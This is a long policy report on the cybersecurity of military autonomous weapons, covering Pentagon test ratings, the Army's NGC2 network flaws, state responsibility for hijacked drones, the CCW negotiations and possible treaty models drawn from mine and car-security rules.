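Of the other six systems assessed for survivability, DOT&E rated four as not survivable and two as partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The rise from 30 to 50 percent is encouraging but may mean little. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more out of twelve would pass about one year in eight. If the survivability figures show progress, the other two rows show a serious decline. More likely, DOT&E assessed a different mix of systems.

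Survivability also covers much more than hacking. A system can fail because it burns too easily when a shell hits it, or because it can't cope with jamming or chemical weapons. Very few of the systems the office oversees are autonomous weapons, and the others include a refueling ship and the Army's payroll software. The ratings therefore show how well the Pentagon secures complicated equipment in general, which is indirect evidence about autonomous weapons.

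The tests have gaps. DOT&E judged 16 of 26 test efforts adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate, which was about normal. In some tests, certain networks or subsystems were off limits to the cyber testers, who could have missed flaws there, so some systems may be less secure than their ratings suggest. DOT&E also recommended testing the supply chain and the facilities where suppliers write software.

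DOT&E reports that the red teams had more trouble gaining and keeping access to military networks in 2025. This may reflect better defences, but the office added that the teams needed more resources, so the red teams may also have fallen behind. DOT&E had reported a similar improvement for 2018. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that the office estimated then that defences were not improving faster than potential enemies' abilities. In its review of 2022, DOT&E wrote that persistent shortages of people and resources limited the red teams' ability to imitate the most capable states.

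#### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop work the law did not require. He expected to save $300 million a year and field weapons faster. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and ended up with 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

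GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach soldiers with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some required testing. A stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

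Breaking Defense reports that DOT&E also dropped 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list after Hegseth's order. Some had ended or merged with others, and in other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The timing isn't clear, because DOT&E's own report still gives a total of 173 at the end of September 2025.

The 2025 ratings provide little evidence of the effect of these cuts, since two-thirds of the fiscal year had passed before Hegseth ordered them. The effect may also be hard to see later, because an office with fewer testers will probably find fewer flaws, and its reports may then make the weapons look more secure.

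### The Army's NGC2 network

The recent history of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network shows in more detail how a military deals with serious flaws. NGC2 is software and hardware that shows commanders where their forces are and helps them plan attacks, direct artillery and operate drones. It isn't an autonomous weapon, but an army could use a network like this to send out target lists, so an intruder in the network might be able to change a drone's targets without hacking the drone.

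In 2025 the Army gave the defence company Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms. Anduril had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the system should be treated as "very high risk". Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published its contents about a month later.

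According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), Chiulli warned that an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access to the system. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, including classified information they had no need to see, and the system kept no record of what users did. The Army had never assessed the security of some third-party applications. One contained 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. According to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

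These were basic omissions, since ordinary businesses limit what employees can open and log what they do. A technician who found an unexplained truck on this system's target list would have had no log to show who added it, and any user could have done so.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true, but many of the complaints were about other companies' applications and how the whole system controlled access. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that by early October the Army was saying it had worked with the developer to mitigate them.

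The Army then tested the system in a series of exercises. An exercise in May 2026 included cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In July the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a simulated battle in the Mojave Desert.

Officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it joins the system, and that the Army had turned away suppliers that couldn't meet its requirements, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They said that in a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. A year earlier, Chiulli complained that the Army couldn't see what was happening inside the system.

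Security also got in the soldiers' way. An earlier version made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the suppliers to redesign the login so that soldiers enter a password once and other checks run in the background. This is a better outcome than a launch code of eight zeros, because the Army made the security measure easier to use instead of letting soldiers bypass it.

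Some soldiers lost access to parts of the system during the exercise, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army still declared the system ready to expand. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough".

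In August GAO recommended preparing a detailed schedule for introducing the system and a long-term cost estimate (Edwards 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization*). By September one corps was receiving two of the system's four layers, and another was due to get all four, starting with software in October (Lawrence 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October Anduril won a further contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

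The repairs were probably real, because the Army described specific measures that address specific complaints in the memo. But almost all the public evidence for them comes from the Army and its contractors. A published test by people outside the Army would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it showed whether a red team could still get in unnoticed.

### Did the incentive to secure weapons work?

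A critic of military self-regulation can read this record as persistent failure, because testers found serious flaws year after year and officials explained some of them away. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's testers had repeatedly found cyber vulnerabilities in WIN-T, the Army network that NGC2 is replacing, and feared that they endangered the many other systems connected to it. About nine years later, the first version of NGC2 lacked basic access controls. The critic might say that an organisation that acted on the danger to itself would have learned from WIN-T to include those controls from the beginning.

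Defenders of the military's security practice can answer that testers exist to find flaws, and that an army that never tested its systems would have none to report. An Army official found the problems in NGC2 while it was still a prototype, and the Army says repairs began within weeks, although no treaty required it to look for the problems or fix them. As far as the public knows, no enemy has used these flaws to turn an American weapon on anyone.

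The number of flaws found doesn't show how well these efforts work, because it rises both when weapons get worse and when testers get better. It would help to know how many flaws the owner repairs, how long the repairs take, and whether weapons enter service before the repairs are finished. Public evidence on these questions is thin and mixed. One programme had fixed one flaw in 20, while the Army seems to have fixed much of what was wrong with NGC2 in under a year. Armed forces appear to have enough incentive to repair many flaws once someone points them out, but not enough to keep obvious ones out of a hurried first version.

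Much of the pressure on the Pentagon came from outside it, though from within the United States, so the American record doesn't show only what a military does in its own interest. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 and made it report to legislators as well as to the defense secretary. GAO works for Congress, and journalists published the NGC2 memo. This counts against the view that armed forces need no outside rules, but it doesn't show that the rules must be international. Domestic oversight also proved fragile, since a defense secretary could remove most of the test office's civilian staff with a single order.

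The ratings also don't show how safe bystanders are. A survivability test measures whether soldiers can complete their mission under attack. If an intruder made a few drones strike civilian trucks while the rest destroyed the enemy's tanks, the unit might well have completed its mission. Directive 3000.09 requires attention to such harm, but DOT&E's public totals don't report it.

### What is public about other countries

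Most armed forces publish nothing comparable to the American reports. Britain comes closest among countries whose practice is partly visible. Since 2023, its Ministry of Defence's Secure by Design policy has made project leaders responsible for security throughout a project's life, instead of relying on an outside accreditor to approve it. In November 2024 the ministry published rules for military AI (JSP 936) that cover security as well as safety and law. But it publishes no yearly count of how many British weapons pass or fail their security tests, so outsiders can't tell how well the rules work.

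Ukraine has the most urgent reasons to secure its equipment, and good reasons to keep its methods secret. In August 2023 its security service said it had stopped Russian military intelligence from using tablets captured on the battlefield to break into Ukrainian command networks. Later that month Britain, the United States and their allies published an analysis of Infamous Chisel, their name for malicious software that Russia had used against the Ukrainian military's Android devices. The analysis supports Ukraine's account of the attack, but not necessarily its claim to have stopped all of it.

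In a 2021 position paper, China called on states to keep military AI safe, reliable and under human control, but the paper does not explain how Chinese forces test their own weapons. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and the vulnerability of AI systems to attack. The articles do not show whether anyone has fixed these problems.

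Israel has built and exported armed drones for decades and says very little about their security. In 2016 *The Intercept* published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that intelligence agencies from two friendly governments, Britain and the United States, had used equipment in Cyprus to intercept video from Israeli drones. The public learned of the weakness only because the documents leaked from one of those governments.

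## What do existing law and the UN talks require?

No treaty sets standards for protecting a drone's software. But armies in combat still have legal duties towards civilians when someone has hacked a weapon, and states have discussed for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers imports, so a country that buys drones from abroad can't leave this review to the manufacturer's government.

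More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye have not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reminded the expert group that Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons. Yet few states are known to conduct these reviews. In a 2006 guide the ICRC could identify only a small number with a review procedure, and later counts have mostly stayed below about two dozen. Other states may conduct reviews without disclosing them, because Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its findings or even to say that it has done a review.

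A drone that is easy to hack might still pass a careful review. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that a state need not foresee every misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. A defence ministry could therefore treat hacking as misuse and leave it out of the review. This is hard to defend for jamming and spoofing, which any drone sent to a war like Ukraine's will routinely face, but easier for a backdoor that nobody suspects. Reviews also take place before a weapon enters service, and lawyers disagree about whether a software update creates a new weapon that needs its own review.

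### Distinction and precautions

The duty of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military targets from civilians and civilian property. They must not use weapons they can't aim at a specific military target. A drone with an occasional software flaw wouldn't be unlawful under this rule, but one that anybody nearby could redirect might well be.

Article 57 of the protocol also requires precautions. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a unit under fire has to do less than a headquarters with a day to plan. The ICRC regards the main duties as customary law, which would bind states outside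 the protocol too.

The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can verify a target by looking at it. With an autonomous weapon, much of the checking has to happen before launch, when an officer approves the target list. It seems reasonable to read the duty to verify as also requiring confirmation that the drones carry the approved list, since the officer's careful review does little good if they carry a different one. No treaty spells this out, but a computer can do the check in seconds by comparing digital fingerprints of the files.

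### Who is responsible for a hijacked weapon?

Suppose an outsider tampers with the army's drones, causing them to kill truck drivers. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed articles on when states are responsible for wrongful acts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them. Under the articles, a state is responsible if the act is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations.

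Which state is responsible, if any, depends on who altered the drones. If a foreign intelligence officer did it, that officer's state is responsible for attacking civilians. If criminals did it, no state is responsible unless one directed or controlled them. Direction or control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed and financed rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their violations of the laws of war because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in question. If one of the army's own soldiers altered the drones, the army's state is responsible even if the soldier was disobeying orders.

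Responsibility also depends on how the intruder interferes. An intruder who takes over a drone's radio link and steers it into a truck carries out the attack. But if the intruder alters the target list, the army's own officers launch the attack, unaware of the change. Their state can't say someone else carried it out, though it can say the officers made an honest mistake. Courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so officers who made proper checks and still missed a skilful forgery have probably broken no rule. The drivers' families may then have a claim only against an intruder nobody can identify.

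Whether poor security breaches a duty depends largely on what the army knew. If it launched the drones near a busy road despite knowing of a serious flaw it could have fixed, it probably failed to take feasible precautions. If its technicians found the truck entry while the drones were in the air, it had to stop them if it could. The rules are harder to apply to an army that never tested its drones, because they address the people who plan an attack, and the careless decision may have been made years earlier in a purchasing office. Lawyers can point to a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, but no international court has decided whether that duty covers software security.

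A case about sea mines suggests that an owner could be liable even if the intruder is never identified. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since the direct evidence was in territory that only Albania controlled. The truck drivers' government would face a similar obstacle, because the army would hold the drones' logs. An army that knew of the tampering and kept quiet would therefore have a weak defence. But the ruling was about a danger that a state knew of in its own waters, and lawyers dispute how far it extends to carelessness or to drones abroad.

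The army could also plead force majeure, which excuses a breach if an unforeseen event beyond the state's control made compliance impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, so an army that knew about a flaw and didn't fix it would struggle to use this plea.

Under existing law, the hijacker is clearly at fault, but a negligent owner is at fault only in some cases. Because the owner's fault depends heavily on what the owner knew, the law could even give a cynical ministry a reason not to look too hard for flaws, although a claimant could reply that the ministry should have known about them.

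### The 2019 principle on hacking

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which, principle (f), deals with hacking. *Weaponssecurity comply or explain*, a master's thesis at Leiden University by van de Pol (2021), quotes it in full. The principle lists four things that "should be considered" when states develop or acquire these weapons: physical protection, other safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", the risk that terrorists will get the weapons, and the risk that the weapons will spread more widely.

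States promised very little by agreeing to this. "Should" expresses a recommendation, and the principles are not binding anyway. A ministry can follow the principle by considering better encryption, deciding that it costs too much and buying the drones without it. The principle sets no standard of protection to measure a weapon against, and it does not mention red teams, repairs or reports to other states. It also covers only development and purchase, not the updates and newly discovered flaws of the following decades. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy, is much more demanding.

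In a 2021 thesis, van de Pol wrote that the cybersecurity of autonomous weapons "lacks a debate" and recommended common standards, with a way to ensure that states follow them.

### What happened to the draft text

India said in September 2026 that the expert group's new elements build on the guiding principles and make them more concrete. For hacking, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS did the reverse, because it had no counterpart to principle (f). Several of its other provisions would still have affected a hacked weapon:

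| Subject | December 2025 draft | Effect on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No provision | None |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the law | Someone might notice odd behaviour, but constant supervision is not required |
| Limits on use | States should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Limits the damage if the intruder can't change the limits |
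| Deactivation | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Could stop a hijacked weapon if the mechanism still works |
| Changes to the mission | States should ensure that the system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | Aimed at machine learning, not intruders |
| Testing | States should test and evaluate, including through realistic simulations | No red team required |
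| Modifications | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Could cover a software update |

The provision on mission parameters comes closest to the truck case but doesn't cover it. It would stop a drone from adding targets without human intervention, but an intruder who adds a truck to the list is human, so the requirement is met. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft before the group in early September allowed only a human to change the target and mission parameters, which leaves the same gap. The drafters could have closed it by adding the word "authorised".

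In July 2026 the chair circulated a stricter version. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), this version requires weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and requires states to test them in "realistic and variable operational environments". Traceability would be especially useful after a hack, because investigators need records to find out who added the truck and when.

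On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, announced that he had removed from the text a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that already bind states.

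More provisions were dropped on the last night. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair proposed stopping the clock so that it was officially still the 4th. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

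Citing the *Washington Post*, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), from China's state news agency, covers the same investigation and describes a closed meeting with the UN's cameras switched off. Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

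The final report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. Diplomats discussed the report at a preparatory meeting a week after its adoption. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said that humans could exercise this control "directly or indirectly". France listed subjects that were missing or needed more work, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a system may change its own mission, the technical details of testing, and accountability in practice. Progress on any of these could help address hacking. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a provision on cybersecurity.

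The American rules that do cover hacking may change too. 谭 reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and that no new version had appeared by late September.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reported that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

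The 128 member states gave the expert group until 2028 to draft an instrument and will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reported. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so the outcome keeps Schialer's end date but not the commitment to a protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the result as diluted.

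The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2025 it objected to the term "human control", arguing that the term was new, that states disagreed about what it meant and that humanitarian law didn't require such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It would rather spell out the existing rules and list measures that help armies follow them. At the September preparatory meeting it said the group needed more time to discuss when and how states should review modified weapons, which would presumably include updated ones.

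Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It holds that existing law fully applies, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons can have humanitarian advantages.

In a much shorter statement, China supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, it had listed the features of weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A drone with a working off switch would not match that description, even if it were easy to hack.

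The seven states want a protocol for several reasons. Austria argued in September that without legal clarity, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Panama doubted the value of repeating the same discussions, and suggested cutting the meetings to at most five days if states agreed to nothing more.

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank stays a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may carry only civilians today. Stop Killer Robots also wants prohibitions. It called for a one-year deadline and said states should reject any mandate that aims for less than a protocol.

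### How many states want a treaty?

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". According to Løvold, 163 countries voted for it, nine abstained, and five (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) voted against it. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against the Assembly's resolution on these weapons. Such resolutions are recommendations, and a government can vote for "an instrument" without wanting a binding one.

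The Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that humanitarian law, human rights law and the UN Charter all apply, while the expert group's September text covers only humanitarian law. The difference would matter if someone hijacked an autonomous weapon in peacetime, when most of humanitarian law doesn't apply.

Campaigners and journalists have published several other counts, which measure different things. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave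 a higher figure, which JURIST describes as covering states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Løvold reports that 130 countries, some of which must be outside the CCW, have signalled support for a new treaty, but no majority is enough under the consensus rule.

### How much did hacking matter?

Hacking barely figured in these positions. At the September meeting, Russia, the United States, China, Austria, Britain, France, India, Switzerland and Panama set out their views on future work without mentioning it. The ICRC's August paper came closer, warning that armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse weapons designed to target people, and that criminals or terrorists might use them. Armenia wanted the expert group's text to address the risk that weapons would be diverted to someone else after a transfer. Both warnings would cover a group that steals a drone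 and changes its targets, but neither covers an intruder who alters a drone while its owner still has it.

Russia and the United States have therefore defended existing law without explaining how it would deal with an owner who neglected security. The seven states' proposal doesn't settle this either, because it sets a timetable for negotiations and leaves the negotiators to decide the prohibitions and restrictions.

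## What could a binding treaty add?

One kind of treaty would ban or restrict some autonomous weapons, leaving fewer to hack. Another would set security standards for the weapons that armies may keep, as governments already do for cars.

Most campaigners want the first kind of treaty. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* describes Stop Killer Robots' "two-tiered" proposal, which would ban weapons that target people using sensor data alone and allow others only under meaningful human control. Neither tier sets a standard for how well an army must protect a weapon's software, but the claim that armies spend too little on security is mainly an argument for the second kind.

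### Fewer weapons or safer ones

Suppose the army with two hundred drones also owned fifty that attack people, and a treaty made it scrap those fifty. An intruder would have fifty fewer weapons to take over, and any undiscovered flaws in those weapons would no longer matter. But the two hundred drones that hunt tanks and radars, whose target list somebody altered, would be as easy to hack as before. The army might also replace the fifty with remotely piloted drones, whose radio links give an intruder another way in.

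A security treaty would make all autonomous weapons harder to hack, but it would also permit weapons that campaigners want to abolish. A government could cite its good security record as a reason to keep them. States could combine the two approaches by banning any weapon that does not meet a security standard.

### Coordination between rivals

An army may rush its drones into service only because it fears that it alone will take the time to test them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty can help here even if its enforcement is weak, because it only has to persuade each army that the other will probably test. Negotiators have to agree on what counts as a full test, parliaments have to ratify the text, and ministries have to pay for the tests, and rivals can observe at least some of these steps.

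States can also delay a treaty's start until the rivals they worry about have joined. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it. This keeps each of them from being bound before the others, but it lets any one of them hold up the treaty. Thirty years later, it is still not in force.

A prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve because each army gains by cheating on a rival that keeps its word. Using the earlier scores, an army gets 3 from each generation of drones when both sides test, 4 when it alone cheats, and 1 when both rush. Suppose that once either army catches the other cheating, the treaty collapses and both rush from then on. If an army cares half as much about each generation of drones as about the one before, it will keep its word only if the chance of getting caught is at least 50 percent. If it cares 80 percent as much, a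 12.5 percent chance is enough.

A treaty works best between armies that expect to compete for decades, and worst in a war that one of them might lose this year. Members could punish cheating, for example by refusing to trade arms with the offending state. But they would still need to detect it, which is difficult when the evidence is secret software and test results.

### Limiting what a hacked weapon can do

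Some rules would limit the damage after a hack succeeds. According to Computer Weekly, Scharre has suggested that autonomous weapons might be acceptable if armies restrict them in "geography, time and the targets being attacked". Restricting the search area is particularly effective because area grows with the square of the radius. If a drone's search radius is cut from 10 kilometres to 5, an intruder who adds trucks to its target list endangers trucks in only a quarter of the area. The restriction has to be in a part of the weapon that the intruder can't change with the same hack.

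Human supervision could stop an attack under way, since an operator who saw the drones hitting trucks could call them off. But a treaty that required supervision would also have to specify what a weapon must do when an enemy jams the operator's link. *Computer Weekly* reports that an executive in Ukraine's drone industry told *Wired* about another company's autonomous machine gun, which fired indiscriminately when somebody jammed its radio signals. The story is second-hand, but a treaty could cover this failure by requiring such a gun to stop firing when it loses its signal.

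A treaty could also restrict sales to states and armed groups that can't protect the weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already requires exporters to assess the risk that conventional arms will end up with an unauthorised user. It does not mention an intruder who takes over a weapon while its owner still has it. A new treaty could add this risk to the assessment and require exporters to supply security fixes for as long as the weapon is in service. But if the rules were too strict, poorer countries would probably buy from sellers outside the treaty, whose drones might be less secure.

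### Shared minimum standards

Minimum standards would help buyers who can't judge how secure software is. In the earlier example, honest suppliers left the market although their software was worth $4 million more to an army than it cost to write. A certificate that only secure software could obtain would keep them in business, provided it cost less than $4 million. Allies would also benefit, since each could check that the others met the minimum before connecting to their networks.

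Treaty standards could also fill a gap in the law. An army that never tested its drones may now be in a better legal position than one that tested them and ignored the results. A treaty could require red-team tests, deadlines for repairing serious flaws and a record of every change to a target list. Skipping a required test would then be a breach in itself, and the truck drivers' government could show the breach without having to prove what the army's officers knew.

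Repair deadlines would address a failure that has already occurred in an American programme, which fixed only one of 20 known vulnerabilities. The deadlines would need exceptions, because a hurried repair can introduce a new flaw.

### Sea mines and the 1907 convention

For more than a century, states have accepted binding technical rules for weapons that operate unattended. Sea mines damaged commercial ships during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a workshop summary, recounts that the leading naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, while rising powers wanted to keep them for blockades and to slow pursuers.

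The result was a compromise, *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An hour gave a fleeing warship time to escape while limiting the danger to other ships. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. States whose mines couldn't do this promised to convert them "as soon as possible", but the convention set no deadline.

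This approach suits hacked weapons because the duty applies when control is lost, whatever the cause. The underlying principle, as Letts (2014) gives it in *Beyond Hague VIII*, is that the side that lays mines must either keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if it loses control. Plotnikov (2025) argues in *International Law on Naval Mines* that a sea drone that uses AI to wait for enemy warships could function much like a mine, so the state that left it there should have to remove it after the war.

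The comparison with mines is weaker for detecting the loss of control. A mine that breaks loose stops pulling on its cable, and a simple mechanism can respond to that, but a hacked drone may detect nothing unusual. A rule for drones would therefore have to require something like a timer that disarms the warhead on schedule, whether or not the drone has detected a problem.

States have followed the convention poorly, partly because of its own terms. It applies only if every state fighting in a war has joined, so one non-member among them frees the rest from its rules. Plotnikov counts only 28 ratifications and notes that Russia never joined. *Mine Warfare and International Law* (Levie, 1972) concludes that the mining campaigns of both world wars clearly showed that the controls were insufficient.

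A recent case looks no better. In April 2026, Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* described reports that Iran had mined the Strait of Hormuz and lost track of the mines. According to American officials, small boats had laid them without mapping their positions, and some had drifted. If so, Iran could hardly have made the mines harmless. The article argues that Iran broke its duty to do so, as well as its duty to warn shipping.

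The convention still has some influence. According to the Chatham House summary, it has become customary law, which binds all states. Plotnikov doubts this but thinks the convention reflects basic principles that do bind everyone. Plotnikov also finds strong grounds to believe that Ukraine follows the convention's rules in the Black Sea.

The text is also outdated. It covers only contact mines and torpedoes, so newer mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field fall outside it. The parties had promised to reopen the subject within seven years or at a Third Peace Conference, but the First World War broke out and the conference never met.

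According to the Chatham House summary, mines that can tell lawful targets from other ships don't need to switch themselves off when they break free. This exception is reasonable if the mine works as designed, but an intruder who changed its target settings would remove the ability that justified the exception. If negotiators made a similar exception for autonomous weapons that identify their targets well, those weapons would lack a safeguard they would need if hacked.

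### Failure limits for scattered land mines

The CCW's *Amended Protocol II*, adopted in 1996, is more precise. Its technical annex sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines fired by artillery or dropped from aircraft. At most 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 of all the mines still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 should still work after 120 days.

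Under the protocol, a mine self-deactivates by irreversibly using up a part it needs, such as a battery. This is a good model for other weapons, because an intruder who takes over a drone's software can't recharge a dead battery. It would offer less protection against a drone that attacks within minutes of launch.

The protocol's record is mixed. It let states postpone the failure limits for up to nine years for mines they already had, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists a declaration by Belarus under this provision. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged Russia, a member, to "fully abide by" the protocol. Handicap International's *Landmine use in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russian forces have confirmed in social media posts that they used drones to lay mines, including the PFM-1. The basic version of the PFM-1 has no self-destruct mechanism. Human Rights Watch has also reported that Ukraine,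 another member, used PFM mines.

The United States had less to change because it had already invested heavily in mines that destroy or deactivate themselves before states adopted the protocol. Its use of such mines is therefore weak evidence that the protocol made a difference. In Meduza's *Pulling at the fine fabric of international humanitarian law* (2024), a campaigner for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines recalls disputing the failure rates claimed for this technology. Deminers must treat every mine they find as live, so even a low failure rate saves them little work.

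Measuring compliance would be much harder for hacking than for mines. An army can scatter mines on a test range and count the failures. If about 3,000 in a row deactivate properly, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. A similar number of drone flights without a hack would prove very little, because a hacker looks for the case that the tests missed, and all the drones may share the same flaw. To be useful, a treaty would have to regulate how armies design, test and repair their weapons rather than set a maximum chance of compromise, because nobody would know whether a weapon met that limit.

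The protocol's definition of a remotely delivered mine fits current technology better than the 1907 text does. It includes mines "dropped from an aircraft", so it covers those now dropped by small drones, although its drafters probably had larger aircraft in mind.

### Cybersecurity rules for cars

UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in 2021, is the closest of the three to a security standard for autonomous weapons. It requires carmakers to have a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for identifying risks, testing protections, and detecting and responding to attacks. A national approval authority, or a laboratory working for it, examines these procedures before the authority grants a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority also checks that the carmaker has applied them to each new type of vehicle. Carmakers must report what their monitoring has found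 at least once a year.

The European Union has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers comply because they can't sell unapproved cars there. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-engined Macan in the EU in 2024 because updating the car's electronics to comply would have cost too much. But good procedures don't guarantee secure cars. In July 2025 the company PCA Cyber Security disclosed Bluetooth flaws that could let an attacker run software in the entertainment systems of some Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Škoda models.

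A weapons treaty could adopt several parts of this system. The regulation sets out what manufacturers must manage but does not prescribe one encryption method, so they can change their methods as attacks improve. Participating governments can also amend it by a four-fifths majority, which is much easier than reaching consensus in the CCW.

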